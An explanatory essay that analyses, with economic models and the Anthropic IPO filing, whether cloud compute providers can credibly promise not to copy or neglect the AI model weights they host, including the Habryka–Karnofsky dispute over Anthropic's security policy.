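# Credible commitments by compute providers to protect customers' model weights

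## What a provider holds and what it promises

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The company that trains a model (the developer) guards its weights closely because anyone with a copy can run the model. Most developers don't own all the computers their models need and rent the rest from compute providers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that operate data centers full of specialized chips. Several of these providers also train their own AI models and sell them to the same public. A developer that rents from one of them puts its main asset on a competitor's machines and relies on that competitor's promise to guard the weights and leave them alone. Economists have long studied such promises under the name of credible commitment.

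### The weights and the machine

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through many layers. At each layer, the computer multiplies the list x by a large grid of stored numbers W and applies a simple fixed function f to the result, giving f(Wx). Real models are more complicated, but most of their arithmetic has this form. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers in all the grids until the model's outputs are good. The weights are the final numbers in the grids. The code that runs them is short by comparison, and a competent rival could write most of it.

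A copy of the weights is also easy to move. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish how large those models are, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second could transfer it out of the building in about 13 minutes.

What a model cost to make is a better guide to what a thief saves by copying its weights than the market value of its developer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone. Someone who copies the finished weights gets the result of that work without paying for the failed experiments. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion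 at its offer price in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, but much of that is staff, customers and contracts for chips, which a thief doesn't get with the weights.

Weights lose much of their value within months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and by September had replaced it with Opus 5.5, which costs about 40 percent less per task. A provider is therefore better placed to benefit from stealing weights than an intruder who gets in once, because the developer keeps putting new models on the provider's machines.

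Encryption protects weights while they sit on a disk or travel over a network, but not normally while the model runs. No chip can run a model on encrypted weights at anything near a useful speed, so the machine decrypts them and keeps them unencrypted in working memory for as long as the model is in use. Whoever controls the machine can read that memory. The provider controls the building, the low-level software that starts each machine, and usually the hypervisor, the program that divides machines among customers. Its engineers could copy the contents of memory without the customer's software detecting it. Unless the developer uses confidential computing, which runs software in a protected area that the operator is not supposed to be able to read, the main obstacle to such copying is the provider's own rules about which employees may do what, and the provider can change those rules.

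The provider also would not have to search for the right machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the billing and technical data providers already collect would probably let them distinguish training a large model from running a finished one, and measure how much computing each job uses. They were considering what regulators might learn from this data, but a malicious provider could use it to find the racks with weights worth copying. Some of those racks would hold unreleased models, since serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's calculation, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use.

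### Restraint and care

A developer wants its provider to promise not to take the model weights for itself and to keep others from taking them. A provider that means to keep the first promise can do so perfectly, and it gives up only what it would have gained by taking the weights. Keeping the second promise costs money every year, and even an honest provider can fail.

The best-developed argument for relying on providers is that they are well placed to protect models. Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers act as "securers" of AI systems, as well as keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. Frontier models attract attackers because they embody large investments and can be misused for financial or political gain. Large providers already spend heavily on guards and network defense because their business depends on keeping clients' data safe, and some of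 them hold classified government data. When several developers use one provider, each gets protection more cheaply than it could alone. Heim and colleagues wanted the protection to cover a model's design, algorithms and training data as well as its weights. They also suggested that governments could make the precautions compulsory, as the United States does for data centers that hold health records or arms-related data. They conceded that hackers have broken into providers before, and that a provider's defenses may achieve little if the developer is careless with its own systems.

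This is a good reason to think that a large provider will guard weights better than a young company could in its own server room. It gives no reason to expect restraint, because the argument treats the provider as a guard against cyber attackers and other hostile parties, not as a possible thief. The access that lets a provider's engineers defend a machine also lets them copy what is on it, so a provider that is very good at care is, if anything, better equipped to break the promise of restraint. When the provider and the developer share the work of security, each can also blame the other after a leak, and third parties may have no way to tell who is right.

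Weights can leave a provider's data center in four ways. An outsider can break in, a single employee can steal them for private reasons, the provider's management can decide to take them, or a government can order the provider to hand them over.

Break-ins and thefts by employees are failures of care. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company warned investors about state-sponsored hackers, people who might take jobs under false identities to reach its secrets, and employees who might share those secrets under pressure. People using false identities could also apply for jobs at a provider. Threatening the provider with lost business does little to deter such an employee directly, because someone who can sell the weights for ten million dollars weighs the money against the risk of prison and hardly considers the employer's contracts. The threat works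 only by giving the provider a reason to watch its staff.

The clearest failure of restraint is a decision by management to access a customer's weights, and most of the economic theory applies to this case. The head of a provider's research division might ask an engineer to look at a rival's model just to learn how it is built, with no plan to sell it. An outside observer could find this hard to distinguish from theft by an employee, and a management under suspicion would have a strong incentive to say that the engineer had acted alone.

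An order from a government fits neither promise well, because the provider may want to refuse and have no lawful way to do so. Heim and colleagues assumed that providers hand over information when a warrant or some other legal power requires it. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense suggests one reason a government might want weights. The company refused to remove certain guardrails from its models, citing domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The dispute was not about custody of the weights, but a government with its own copy would not have to ask the company to remove guardrails. The most a provider can honestly promise is probably to contest the order in court and to tell the customer about it, if the law allows.

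### Who hosts whom

Anthropic filed its share-offering document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, and amended it twice in November. In it, the company described its agreements with providers in unusual detail. The table gives the main hosting agreements as Tom's Hardware listed them. The higher figure for Google comes from the November 2 amendment, which Rijo (2026) reported on in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

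| Provider | Chips | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Frontier models of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google's TPUs | At least $114.5 billion, later about $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Yes (Gemini) |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes (Grok) |
| Amazon | Various, including Amazon's Trainium | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes |
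| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Yes |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | None of note |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | None of note |

Anthropic rents mostly from its competitors. The four providers that build rival models account for about $397 billion of the $483 billion in the table, or 82 percent. That share is rough because some of the sums are minimums and others are ceilings, but no plausible correction would change the conclusion.

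Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in a confidential draft of the document, which Reuters saw in September. The company noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors. It wrote that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). Anthropic went on to describe how it could lose computing power if a provider curtailed, repriced or ended its access. Losing computing power is a different danger from having weights copied, and a developer notices it at once.

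SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, hosts a competitor's model at the site where it trains its own. SpaceX stated in its May 2026 share-offering document that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, a data center where it had just sold computing capacity to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic was then to pay $1.25 billion a month. By October the companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expected in December. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

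Anthropic has other large commitments that are not hosting in the same sense. It leases TPU equipment from the chip company Broadcom for about $161.2 billion and has a supply agreement with the chipmaker AMD that it expects to exceed $20 billion. A company that leases out equipment can read the weights on it only if it also runs the machines or keeps hidden access to them. Anthropic told investors that it was moving from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centers and directly leased chips, as CNA reported. This should take some of its weights out of competitors' buildings, though not most of them soon. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, totaled $900.9 billion in the amendment of November 10, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A further $150 billion to $175 billion may fall due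 under arrangements without a fixed sum, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

Using many providers protects a developer against losing all its computing power at once, but it has a drawback for keeping the weights secret. If the same model runs in the data centers of four or five companies and someone finds an unauthorized copy, each company can blame the others.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has relied more heavily on a single host. Microsoft is its largest supplier of computing and one of its investors. In the accounts capefearadvisors analyzed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. That source is an adviser's newsletter, which is weaker evidence than a company filing. OpenAI is also building data centers under a $500 billion plan called Stargate. It expects to share the costs with the investors SoftBank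 and MGX and with Oracle, a cloud company without a leading model of its own. Google, by contrast, trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centers, so it does not need a provider to promise to protect its weights.

### When a promise is credible

A commitment is credible if the party that makes it will still find it best to keep it when the time comes. Sincerity at signing is not enough, because five years into a contract the provider may have new managers, or its own models may have fallen behind, and the customer's weights will then be more tempting.

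The simplest test compares what the provider stands to gain and to lose. Let G be its gain from taking the weights, p the chance that someone catches it, and L its loss in that case. If it keeps the promise, it neither gains nor loses. If it breaks the promise, it gains G for certain and loses L with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by G − pL. The promise holds when this number is negative, that is, when

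p × L > G.

In an invented example, a provider would lose $20 billion in canceled contracts and damages if customers learned that it had taken a developer's weights. Openly selling access to the stolen model might earn it $10 billion, but with a 90 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is $18 billion, so the theft isn't worthwhile. If its researchers only study the weights in private to improve their own model, the gain is $1 billion, but the chance of discovery is 3 percent. The expected loss is then $0.6 billion, so the theft is profitable. Since a provider considering theft will choose the use that suits it best, its promise has to hold against the most tempting use. With the other figures unchanged, the promise would hold against private study if the chance of discovery rose above 5 percent, or if the loss from discovery rose above about $33 billion.

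The test assumes that the provider has no conscience and no dislike of risk. Most managers have both, which gives the developer some reassurance. But a developer cannot inspect a provider's conscience, so it is hard to tell a promise that rests on conscience from an empty one. The test also treats the provider as one person. The manager who gains from a better model may have moved to another company by the time anyone discovers the theft, so L is small for that manager.

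The inequality also applies to how carefully a provider secures the weights. G is then the money the provider saves by skimping on security, and p is the chance that the skimping is discovered, most likely through a break-in. The test is less useful for government orders, because refusing one would also seriously harm the provider, and customers may forgive a provider that had no choice.

Of the three quantities, p is the most worrying. Copying weights leaves the original in place and the model keeps working as before, so the developer may never notice the theft. It might learn of it from an informant, from records of an unusually large data transfer, or from a rival product that behaves suspiciously like its own. But the provider holds many of the relevant records. Heim and colleagues counted record keeping among the useful services of providers, partly because it helps investigators establish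 afterwards who did what. It is much less useful when the provider itself is the suspect.

Ordinary searches do not help much either. The developer pays the provider to host the weights, so finding them on the provider's premises does not prove wrongdoing. An investigator would have to show that somebody made an extra copy or put the weights to a forbidden use. If a theft is discovered, the provider cannot undo it by returning the weights, because nobody can be sure that it has not kept another copy. To be deterred, the provider must therefore face some loss other than having to return the weights.

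A mechanism that makes the promise more believable must therefore lower G, raise p or raise L. Reputation raises L by the value of the business that the provider would lose, and a boycott raises L further because customers who suffered no theft also withdraw their business. Shared records of past cheating help those customers act, and may raise p a little by pooling small suspicions. Contracts and trade secret law add damages to L, and a contract can also give the developer a right to inspect, which raises p. A provider that would forfeit money if caught has a higher L, while one that owns part of the developer has a lower G, since it would be stealing partly from itself. A provider with a rival model of its own has a higher G. Audits raise p. Confidential computing lowers G, because weights that the provider cannot read are worth little to it. A guarantor is a second party that backs the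 provider's promise, and it helps if it has more to lose than the provider does or if developers have better reasons to trust it.

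## Reputation and its limits

If customers learned that a provider had taken a developer's weights, the provider would lose some of the business that depends on their trust. This deterrent needs no court, auditor or special chip. It is probably the main reason many people find it hard to imagine Amazon, Google or Microsoft stealing from the companies whose models they host. How well it works depends on how much the provider earns from being trusted and how long it expects to keep earning it.

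### What trust is worth

Let π be the profit that a provider earns each year because customers trust it, over and above what it could earn from the same machines if they didn't. Let r be the yearly rate at which it discounts future money, so that a dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars today. Suppose that customers who learn of a theft stop trusting the provider the following year and never start again. The provider's loss is then

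L = π/(1 + r) + π/(1 + r)² + π/(1 + r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by (1 + r) gives (1 + r)L = π + L, so L = π/r. The test for a credible promise, p × L > G, then becomes

p × π/r > G.

A provider that earns $2 billion a year from trust and discounts at 10 percent has $20 billion to lose, as in the earlier example of secretly studying a rival's weights. That theft would gain it $1 billion and has a 3 percent chance of discovery, so the risk of losing trust would deter the provider only if it earned more than $3.3 billion a year from trust. The threshold is the same for a provider that plans to copy every new model until it is caught, because it faces the same choice each year.

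Slow discovery weakens the deterrent. If customers learn of the theft five years after it happens, the provider keeps earning its $2 billion a year until then, and the present value of its later losses, measured on the day of the theft, is only about $12.4 billion.

AI developers ask their own customers for similar trust. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, consider whether developers might use the business data that companies feed into their models to build competing products, although every major developer promises not to train on it. They accept that a developer would risk serious harm to its reputation if anyone found out, but doubt that this would deter one that expects to succeed in secret or one with enough market power to take the data openly. Applied to hosting, the first case has a low p and the second a low L. L may be low when computing is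 scarce, because a developer that discovers a theft may have nowhere else to run its models and may have to keep paying the provider that stole them.

### Honesty needs a profit margin

If providers undercut each other until the price of hosting just covers its cost, π in the formula is zero and a provider loses nothing when its customers leave.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models reputation in markets for ordinary goods whose quality buyers can't check before they pay. The model makes honesty harder to sustain by assuming that courts do not enforce contracts and that managers care only about money. But it also makes honesty much easier to sustain by assuming that when a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period, and nobody ever again buys from it anything they can't inspect beforehand. Even so, firms in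 the model always cheat if the price equals the cost of honest production. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for high quality, so nobody supplies it.

In the model, a price above cost keeps a firm honest. The extra income must be worth more over the years than the one-time gain from cheating, and Klein and Leffler compare it to "protection money" that customers pay for good behavior. They note that Adam Smith made a similar observation in 1776, when he attributed the high wages of goldsmiths and jewelers to the precious materials people entrusted to them.

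In their model, raising the price also makes cheating more profitable, because the cheat sells its shoddy goods at the higher price. But the cheat benefits from the price increase only once, while an honest firm benefits every year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a high enough price therefore keeps firms honest unless a cheating firm can add more than 20 times its honest output.

Klein and Leffler did not write about computing or the custody of secrets, and they assumed outright theft away. Extending their argument to model weights helps the developer in one respect, because what a thief gains from the weights does not depend on the rent. Every extra dollar of profit on hosting raises L and leaves G alone. The trouble is p. Rearranging the condition gives the yearly profit that honesty requires:

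π > r × G/p.

With a discount rate of 10 percent, a provider that could gain $1 billion by copying a customer's weights would need a profit of $0.1 billion a year to stay honest if it were certain to be caught. But copying a file is hard to notice, and if the chance of being caught is 3 percent, the provider would need $3.3 billion a year, or 33 times as much.

A developer should therefore be a little wary of a provider that it has bargained down to cost. Large revenue from a contract doesn't guarantee a large π either, because π includes only what the provider earns above both its costs and what it could earn from other customers. SpaceXAI's agreement with Anthropic is due to bring in about $3.1 billion a month, but most of that may go on chips, power and debt, or the same machines might earn nearly as much from another customer.

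Klein and Leffler also explain how firms can look unprofitable and still have something to lose. High prices attract new firms, but these can't win customers by charging less, since customers take a low price as a sign of cheating. Instead, they compete by spending on things like an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop, which work like collateral because they would be worthless if the firm lost its good name.

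An asset backs a provider's promise to protect model weights only to the extent that it loses value when customers leave. Data centers cost billions of dollars and cannot be moved, but while chips are scarce, a provider that lost its customers' trust could rent its machines to less cautious customers or train its own models on them. Its name, security certifications and long relationships with cautious customers would be harder to resell. If the shortage of computing ended, the provider would have more to lose by breaking its promise, because an empty data center would stay empty for longer.

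### Business from other customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run computers for banks, hospitals, shops and governments. If some of these customers would leave after a theft of model weights, their business adds to L, even though the provider never intended to take their data.

The underlying theory comes from the study of price fixing. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, found conditions under which competing in several markets at once helps companies keep prices high. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example. Two firms sell identical goods, and each could take the whole market for one period by undercutting the other, after which prices would collapse. Let δ be the value today of a dollar in the next period. Cooperation survives if δ is at least 0.5. In a second market, where the firms meet less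 often and so discount the next period by δ², it survives only if δ is at least 0.707. If cheating in either market ends cooperation in both, cooperation survives in both when δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ to be at least 0.618.

At a δ of 0.65, for instance, the first market has 0.15 to spare and the second falls about 0.08 short, so the surplus covers the shortfall. Linking the markets helps only because one of them has a surplus. In what Bernheim and Whinston call an irrelevance result, linking adds nothing when the markets are identical and everyone can see what everyone else does, because the temptation doubles along with the penalty.

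The same reasoning can apply to hosting, though neither work mentions it. Suppose a large provider earns a yearly profit of $2 billion from hosting AI developers and $30 billion from everyone else, and a proven theft would eliminate a tenth of the other profit. It then has $5 billion a year at stake, so L is $50 billion. At a 3 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is $1.5 billion, enough to deter the $1 billion theft. A provider that earns the same $2 billion from developers and has no other business would go ahead with the theft.

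How much a provider's other customers deter it from copying weights depends on what they store on its machines. A provider has little use for a hospital's appointment records, so the hospital's business gives it more to lose if it is caught and almost nothing more to steal. A second AI developer adds revenue but also another set of weights worth copying, so a provider that hosted ten developers and no one else might be no more trustworthy than one that hosted a single developer.

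The figure of a tenth is a guess, because it is hard to predict how many ordinary customers would leave. A bank might leave because it concludes that a provider willing to read one customer's memory would read another's. Or it might stay because it thinks nobody wants its payroll files and moving to another cloud would take years. How customers might agree to leave together is a separate problem.

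Linking markets also has a drawback when customers can't tell cheating from bad luck. Thomas imagines two markets in which demand drops by chance a quarter of the time and firms respond to every drop as if someone had cheated. The probability that cooperation breaks down in both markets is 1 in 16 if they are separate, but 7 in 16 if they are linked so that a drop in either ends cooperation in both. Thomas admits that such strategies are too simple, but the same problem applies to model weights, which can leak through a break-in that the provider did its best to prevent. If every hospital and bank left after every leak, an honest provider could lose its whole business because of a hacker, so it would have less to gain from being honest.

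By this measure, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the most to lose. Specialized providers such as Lambda and Nscale have less to lose in dollars, though not necessarily as a share of their business. Losing Anthropic as a customer might ruin a small company, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, which may be less than the weights would sell for. SpaceXAI is new to hosting, and its parent company's rocket launch and satellite internet customers have little reason to care how it treats Anthropic. This ranking considers only L, the amount a provider could lose. Lambda and Nscale may also have less to gain from stealing weights, because they have no leading model of their own to improve with them.

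### The dispute over Anthropic's security policy

On November 18, 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would join Amazon and Google in hosting its models. The same day, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), in which he accused the company of breaking its own security rules. The accusation led to an unusually open argument about whether a developer should treat its own compute providers as possible thieves of its model weights.

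The rules at issue were in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), part of the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic had promised to protect its more capable models under what it called the ASL-3 Security Standard, which required it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." The attackers it listed included "corporate espionage teams," criminal hackers, terrorist groups and the company's own employees.

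Habryka argued that Anthropic's commitment to protect its model weights must cover espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude was available in so many of their cloud regions that the weights had to be stored in many ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, a team could reach the machines, alter the entry logs and take as long as it needed. Protecting a computer's memory from someone with unlimited physical access is extremely difficult, and Anthropic had itself published a paper on the measures data centers would need to do it, most of which were not yet standard practice. Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably not keeping its promise. He didn't think the company was being especially reckless, and wasn't even sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world, but he thought a company should keep its written commitments.

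Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it ran its models, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that a May 14, 2025 change to the policy had dealt with the concern.

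That change had removed "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers Anthropic promised to protect against. The version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) lists it as a minor revision to a footnote. The footnote defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. Read literally, this might describe many people at a compute provider, but Anthropic had not defined the word "insider".

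Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thought Habryka's scenario fell outside the policy. He read "insider" broadly and cited a definition by the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to support this reading. Habryka said that everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while readers of the policy would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. He thought there was a 75 percent chance that a neutral judge would side with him.

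Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. He said he had taken "insiders" to mean people with such authorization, and he didn't know why the footnote was worded as it was. An executive who runs a data center can reach the machines but presumably isn't authorized to look at a customer's weights, so on Karnofsky's reading the promise covered theft by that executive after all. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against such people, though he said that the judgment was not his to make and that he didn't know all the details. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was well protected against them, and the discussion ended there.

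Habryka seems to have had the stronger argument about the policy's wording. The explanation of the May 2025 change, which Anthropic still includes at the end of its policy, refers to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". That phrase fits Anthropic's own employees much better than the staff of three other companies. Karnofsky had a better case about the standard's purpose. Anthropic had designed it mainly to stop terrorists and other small groups from using a model to make weapons, and that danger would not increase much if Microsoft stole a copy of Claude. But a developer can't use a standard with that purpose to judge whether its trade secrets are safe from its compute provider.

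Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, no longer contains the list of attackers or the specific promise that Habryka accused the company of breaking. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to report on them in periodic risk reports. Karnofsky had said that he would push for clearer wording in the next version, but the new text does not make clear whether a provider's executives count as insiders.

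### How much a scandal would have to cost

Karnofsky also doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and he thought their executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. Habryka agreed that the scenario was unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three had an espionage team capable of the theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

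Max Hodak, a neurotechnology entrepreneur, thought even this estimate was far too high. In a Twitter exchange that Habryka copied into the discussion, Hodak argued that Microsoft would lose far more market value if it were caught than it could gain from the theft. He added that the theft would be a felony that could send executives to prison, and put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero.

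Hodak's first point compares L with G and leaves out p. Habryka replied that everything depends on the chance of getting caught, and described a world that he thought could arrive within months. In it, 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on whether it has the best AI model, stealing Anthropic's weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent. The gain is then

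G = 0.30 × 0.10 = 3 percent of the company's value.

If the theft would gain the company 3 percent of its value and has a 10 percent chance of discovery, it loses money on average only if getting caught would cost more than 3/0.10 = 30 percent of that value. With a 50 percent chance, a loss of more than 6 percent would be enough. If the chance is below 3 percent, no loss is large enough, because shareholders can't lose more than the company's entire value.

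Habryka's figure for the gain may be too high. Microsoft was worth about $3.7 trillion when he wrote, so his 3 percent was about $110 billion. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on computing for research, training and internal use. If Microsoft could get an equally good model by spending $12 billion itself, the theft would gain it only about 0.3 percent of its market value, and a loss of a little over 3 percent would deter it at the same odds. Habryka's figure makes sense only if the weights provide something that money can't buy quickly, such as a lead when being first matters a great deal.

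Habryka compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's. The carmaker had equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. After US regulators exposed this in September 2015, Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third in two trading days. By 2020 it had paid more than €31 billion in fines and settlements, about 40 percent of the company's value just before the scandal. A loss on that scale would exceed Habryka's threshold of 30 percent, though not by much.

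Microsoft would probably not lose a similar share. Fines and damages depend mostly on the harm done rather than the offender's size, and Volkswagen's €31 billion in costs would be only about 1 percent of Microsoft's $3.7 trillion market value. To lose 30 percent, Microsoft would have to lose many customers, and Volkswagen kept most of its own. It sold 10.3 million vehicles in 2016, more than any other carmaker, and its share price had recovered by early 2018. Cloud customers might be less forgiving because they would fear for their own secrets, whereas Volkswagen's diesel owners still had cars that drove well.

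The case also counts against Hodak's confidence that executives would never take such a risk. People at Volkswagen committed a plain fraud for years under ordinary commercial pressure, and some of them went to prison. They did so even though outsiders could check the cars in a way they cannot check a provider's data center: anyone could buy a car and measure its exhaust on the road, which is how researchers first noticed the problem.

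### The last-period problem

Reputation restrains a provider only while it has future sales to lose. Klein and Leffler show what happens if everyone knows the date on which a firm will close. In the final period the firm has no later sales to lose, so it cheats whatever the price. Customers know this and won't pay for quality in that period. The firm therefore loses nothing later by cheating in the period before, so it cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so customers never trust the firm.

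Real companies rarely have a known closing date, and Klein and Leffler note that the mechanism can survive if customers are unsure when the end will come. Uncertainty still makes it weaker. Let h be the chance each year that the profits from trust come to an end, or stop mattering to the provider. The loss from discovery becomes

L = π × (1 − h)/(r + h).

If $2 billion a year is at stake and the discount rate is 10 percent, L is $20 billion when h is zero and about $5.3 billion when h is 20 percent.

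Hosting profits could stop mattering to a provider if, for example, developers moved their models into their own data centers. Some people expect that a company with sufficiently capable AI models could use them to speed up its own research until nobody could catch up. A provider that believed it or a competitor was close to such a lead would also care much less about its hosting income in ten years' time.

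The same development would raise G. Stolen weights now save a rival some research and lose much of their value within months. A model that could do the work of an entire research staff would also help the thief build later models. Anthropic's current policy treats this ability as a separate threshold and recommends that developers who reach it protect their weights even against very well-funded attackers. Anthropic adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights, but no such regime exists yet. Karnofsky doubts that executives would approve a theft, but he has a similar reservation about future capabilities, so he and Habryka may disagree more about timing than about what could happen.

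Growth has the opposite effect for now. Klein and Leffler observe that a firm with rising demand needs a smaller profit margin to stay honest, because it has more future business to lose. If the $2 billion grew by 5 percent a year, L would be $42 billion instead of $20 billion. Providers therefore have good reason to keep their commitments during a building boom, but they would have less if they expected the boom to end.

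A clean record is weak evidence that a provider can be trusted. A provider that acts on principle and one that acts only out of self-interest will both keep the promise as long as p × L exceeds G, so years of good behavior under a small temptation do little to distinguish them. The provider may also have stolen weights without being caught. Suppose a developer initially believes there is a 10 percent chance that its provider copies its weights every year, and each theft has a 3 percent chance of being discovered. After five years without a discovery, the developer should still put the chance at about 8.7 percent.

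## Boycotts by customers acting together

A provider that cheats one developer has much more to lose if its other customers also leave. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds in medieval Europe let the rulers of trading cities make believable promises of safety to foreign merchants, because a guild could organize a boycott of any ruler who broke one. A developer whose weights sit on a competitor's machines has a problem similar to the merchants', though the article doesn't mention computing or secrets.

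A merchant who took goods to a foreign city put them within reach of its ruler and its people. In Boston, England, around 1241, a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of not repaying a loan, and a crowd of English merchants beat and robbed the Flemings. A ruler could seize goods himself, or save money by not stopping others from seizing them. Merchants therefore needed both restraint and care from a ruler, as developers do from a provider. They could rarely retaliate by force, since the stone castles of the time gave defenders the advantage, but they could stop coming to the city.

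### The merchants and the city

*Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (Greif, 2006) presents the model in four versions, which differ in what the merchants know and how well they can organize. In all of them, a city deals year after year with many identical merchants. If x merchants come in a given year, the total value of their trade is f(x). This value grows with x up to a maximum at x*, the efficient volume of trade, beyond which additional merchants hinder each other's trade.

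Each year the city taxes trade worth f(x) at a rate τ and spends a share c of that value on protecting the merchants, so an honest city earns (τ − c) × f(x). If it leaves a fraction ε of the merchants unprotected, it saves ε × c × f(x) that year. Merchants also spend a share κ of the value of their goods on trading costs, so a protected merchant keeps a share 1 − τ − κ, while an unprotected one loses the goods and still pays the tax and the trading costs.

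Suppose that the efficient number of merchants is 1,000 and that together they trade goods worth 1 million marks a year. The city taxes this trade at 6 percent of its value and spends 5 percent on protection, which leaves it a profit of 10,000 marks a year. The city discounts future money at r = 10 percent. If only a share u of the merchants come, trade is worth 1 million × (2u − u²) marks a year, so half of the merchants would still do three quarters of the business.

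In the first version, called bilateral reputation, merchants know only how the city has treated them personally, and a cheated merchant never returns. If the city leaves one merchant unprotected, it saves 50 marks. The merchant's absence then reduces the value of trade by only 1 mark a year, because the other 999 merchants take over nearly all of the lost business. The city's profit falls by a hundredth of a mark a year, which is worth a tenth of a mark today, so the city gains almost 50 marks by cheating.

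The general result has the same cause. Let f′(x) be the value that one more merchant adds. When the city starts to cheat a small fraction of its merchants, its gain per unit of that fraction is

c × f(x*) − (τ − c) × x* × f′(x*)/r.

f is at its maximum at the efficient volume x*, so f′(x*) is zero and the second term vanishes. The gain is then positive however patient the city is and however high the tax. Bilateral reputation can support honest trade only at a smaller volume, where each merchant is still worth something to the city.

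In the second version, news spreads by word of mouth, so each time the city cheats a merchant, a few others hear about it and also stay away. This multiplies the city's future loss by a fixed number K, but if each merchant is infinitely small, that loss is zero and stays zero. The merchants in the example are not infinitely small, so the loss is not exactly zero. If five merchants leave after the city cheats one, the city loses 2.5 marks, less than the 50 it saved by cheating. Its loss would exceed its saving only if 23 merchants left, or 45 in a city with 4,000 such merchants.

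In the third version, a guild tells all the merchants when the city has cheated, and they all stay away for good. The city now has to consider its average profit per merchant instead of the profit from the last one, and honesty is its best policy if

c ≤ (τ − c)/r.

In the example, the left side is 5 percent and the right side is 10 percent. A city that cheated every merchant at once would save 50,000 marks and lose future profits worth 100,000. In the model, the guild's chance of noticing an abuse only needs to be at least as large as the share of merchants abused. If the city cheats one merchant in a thousand, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough, because the city then saves 50 marks but expects to lose 100.

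This version is weakest in explaining why merchants obey the guild. They stay away because they expect the city to rob anyone who comes during a boycott, and the city would do so because it expects no future trade whatever it does. Greif finds this implausible, since a city desperate for trade would try to win merchants back. Its offer could also be believable, because each merchant is worth more to the city when fewer come, so bilateral reputation starts to protect them again.

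In the example, bilateral reputation works for up to about 667 merchants, who would do 89 percent of the original trade. Suppose the city cheats a third of its merchants, and the other two thirds ignore the boycott. The city saves about 16,700 marks immediately but loses future profits worth about 11,100, so the guild's threat no longer deters it.

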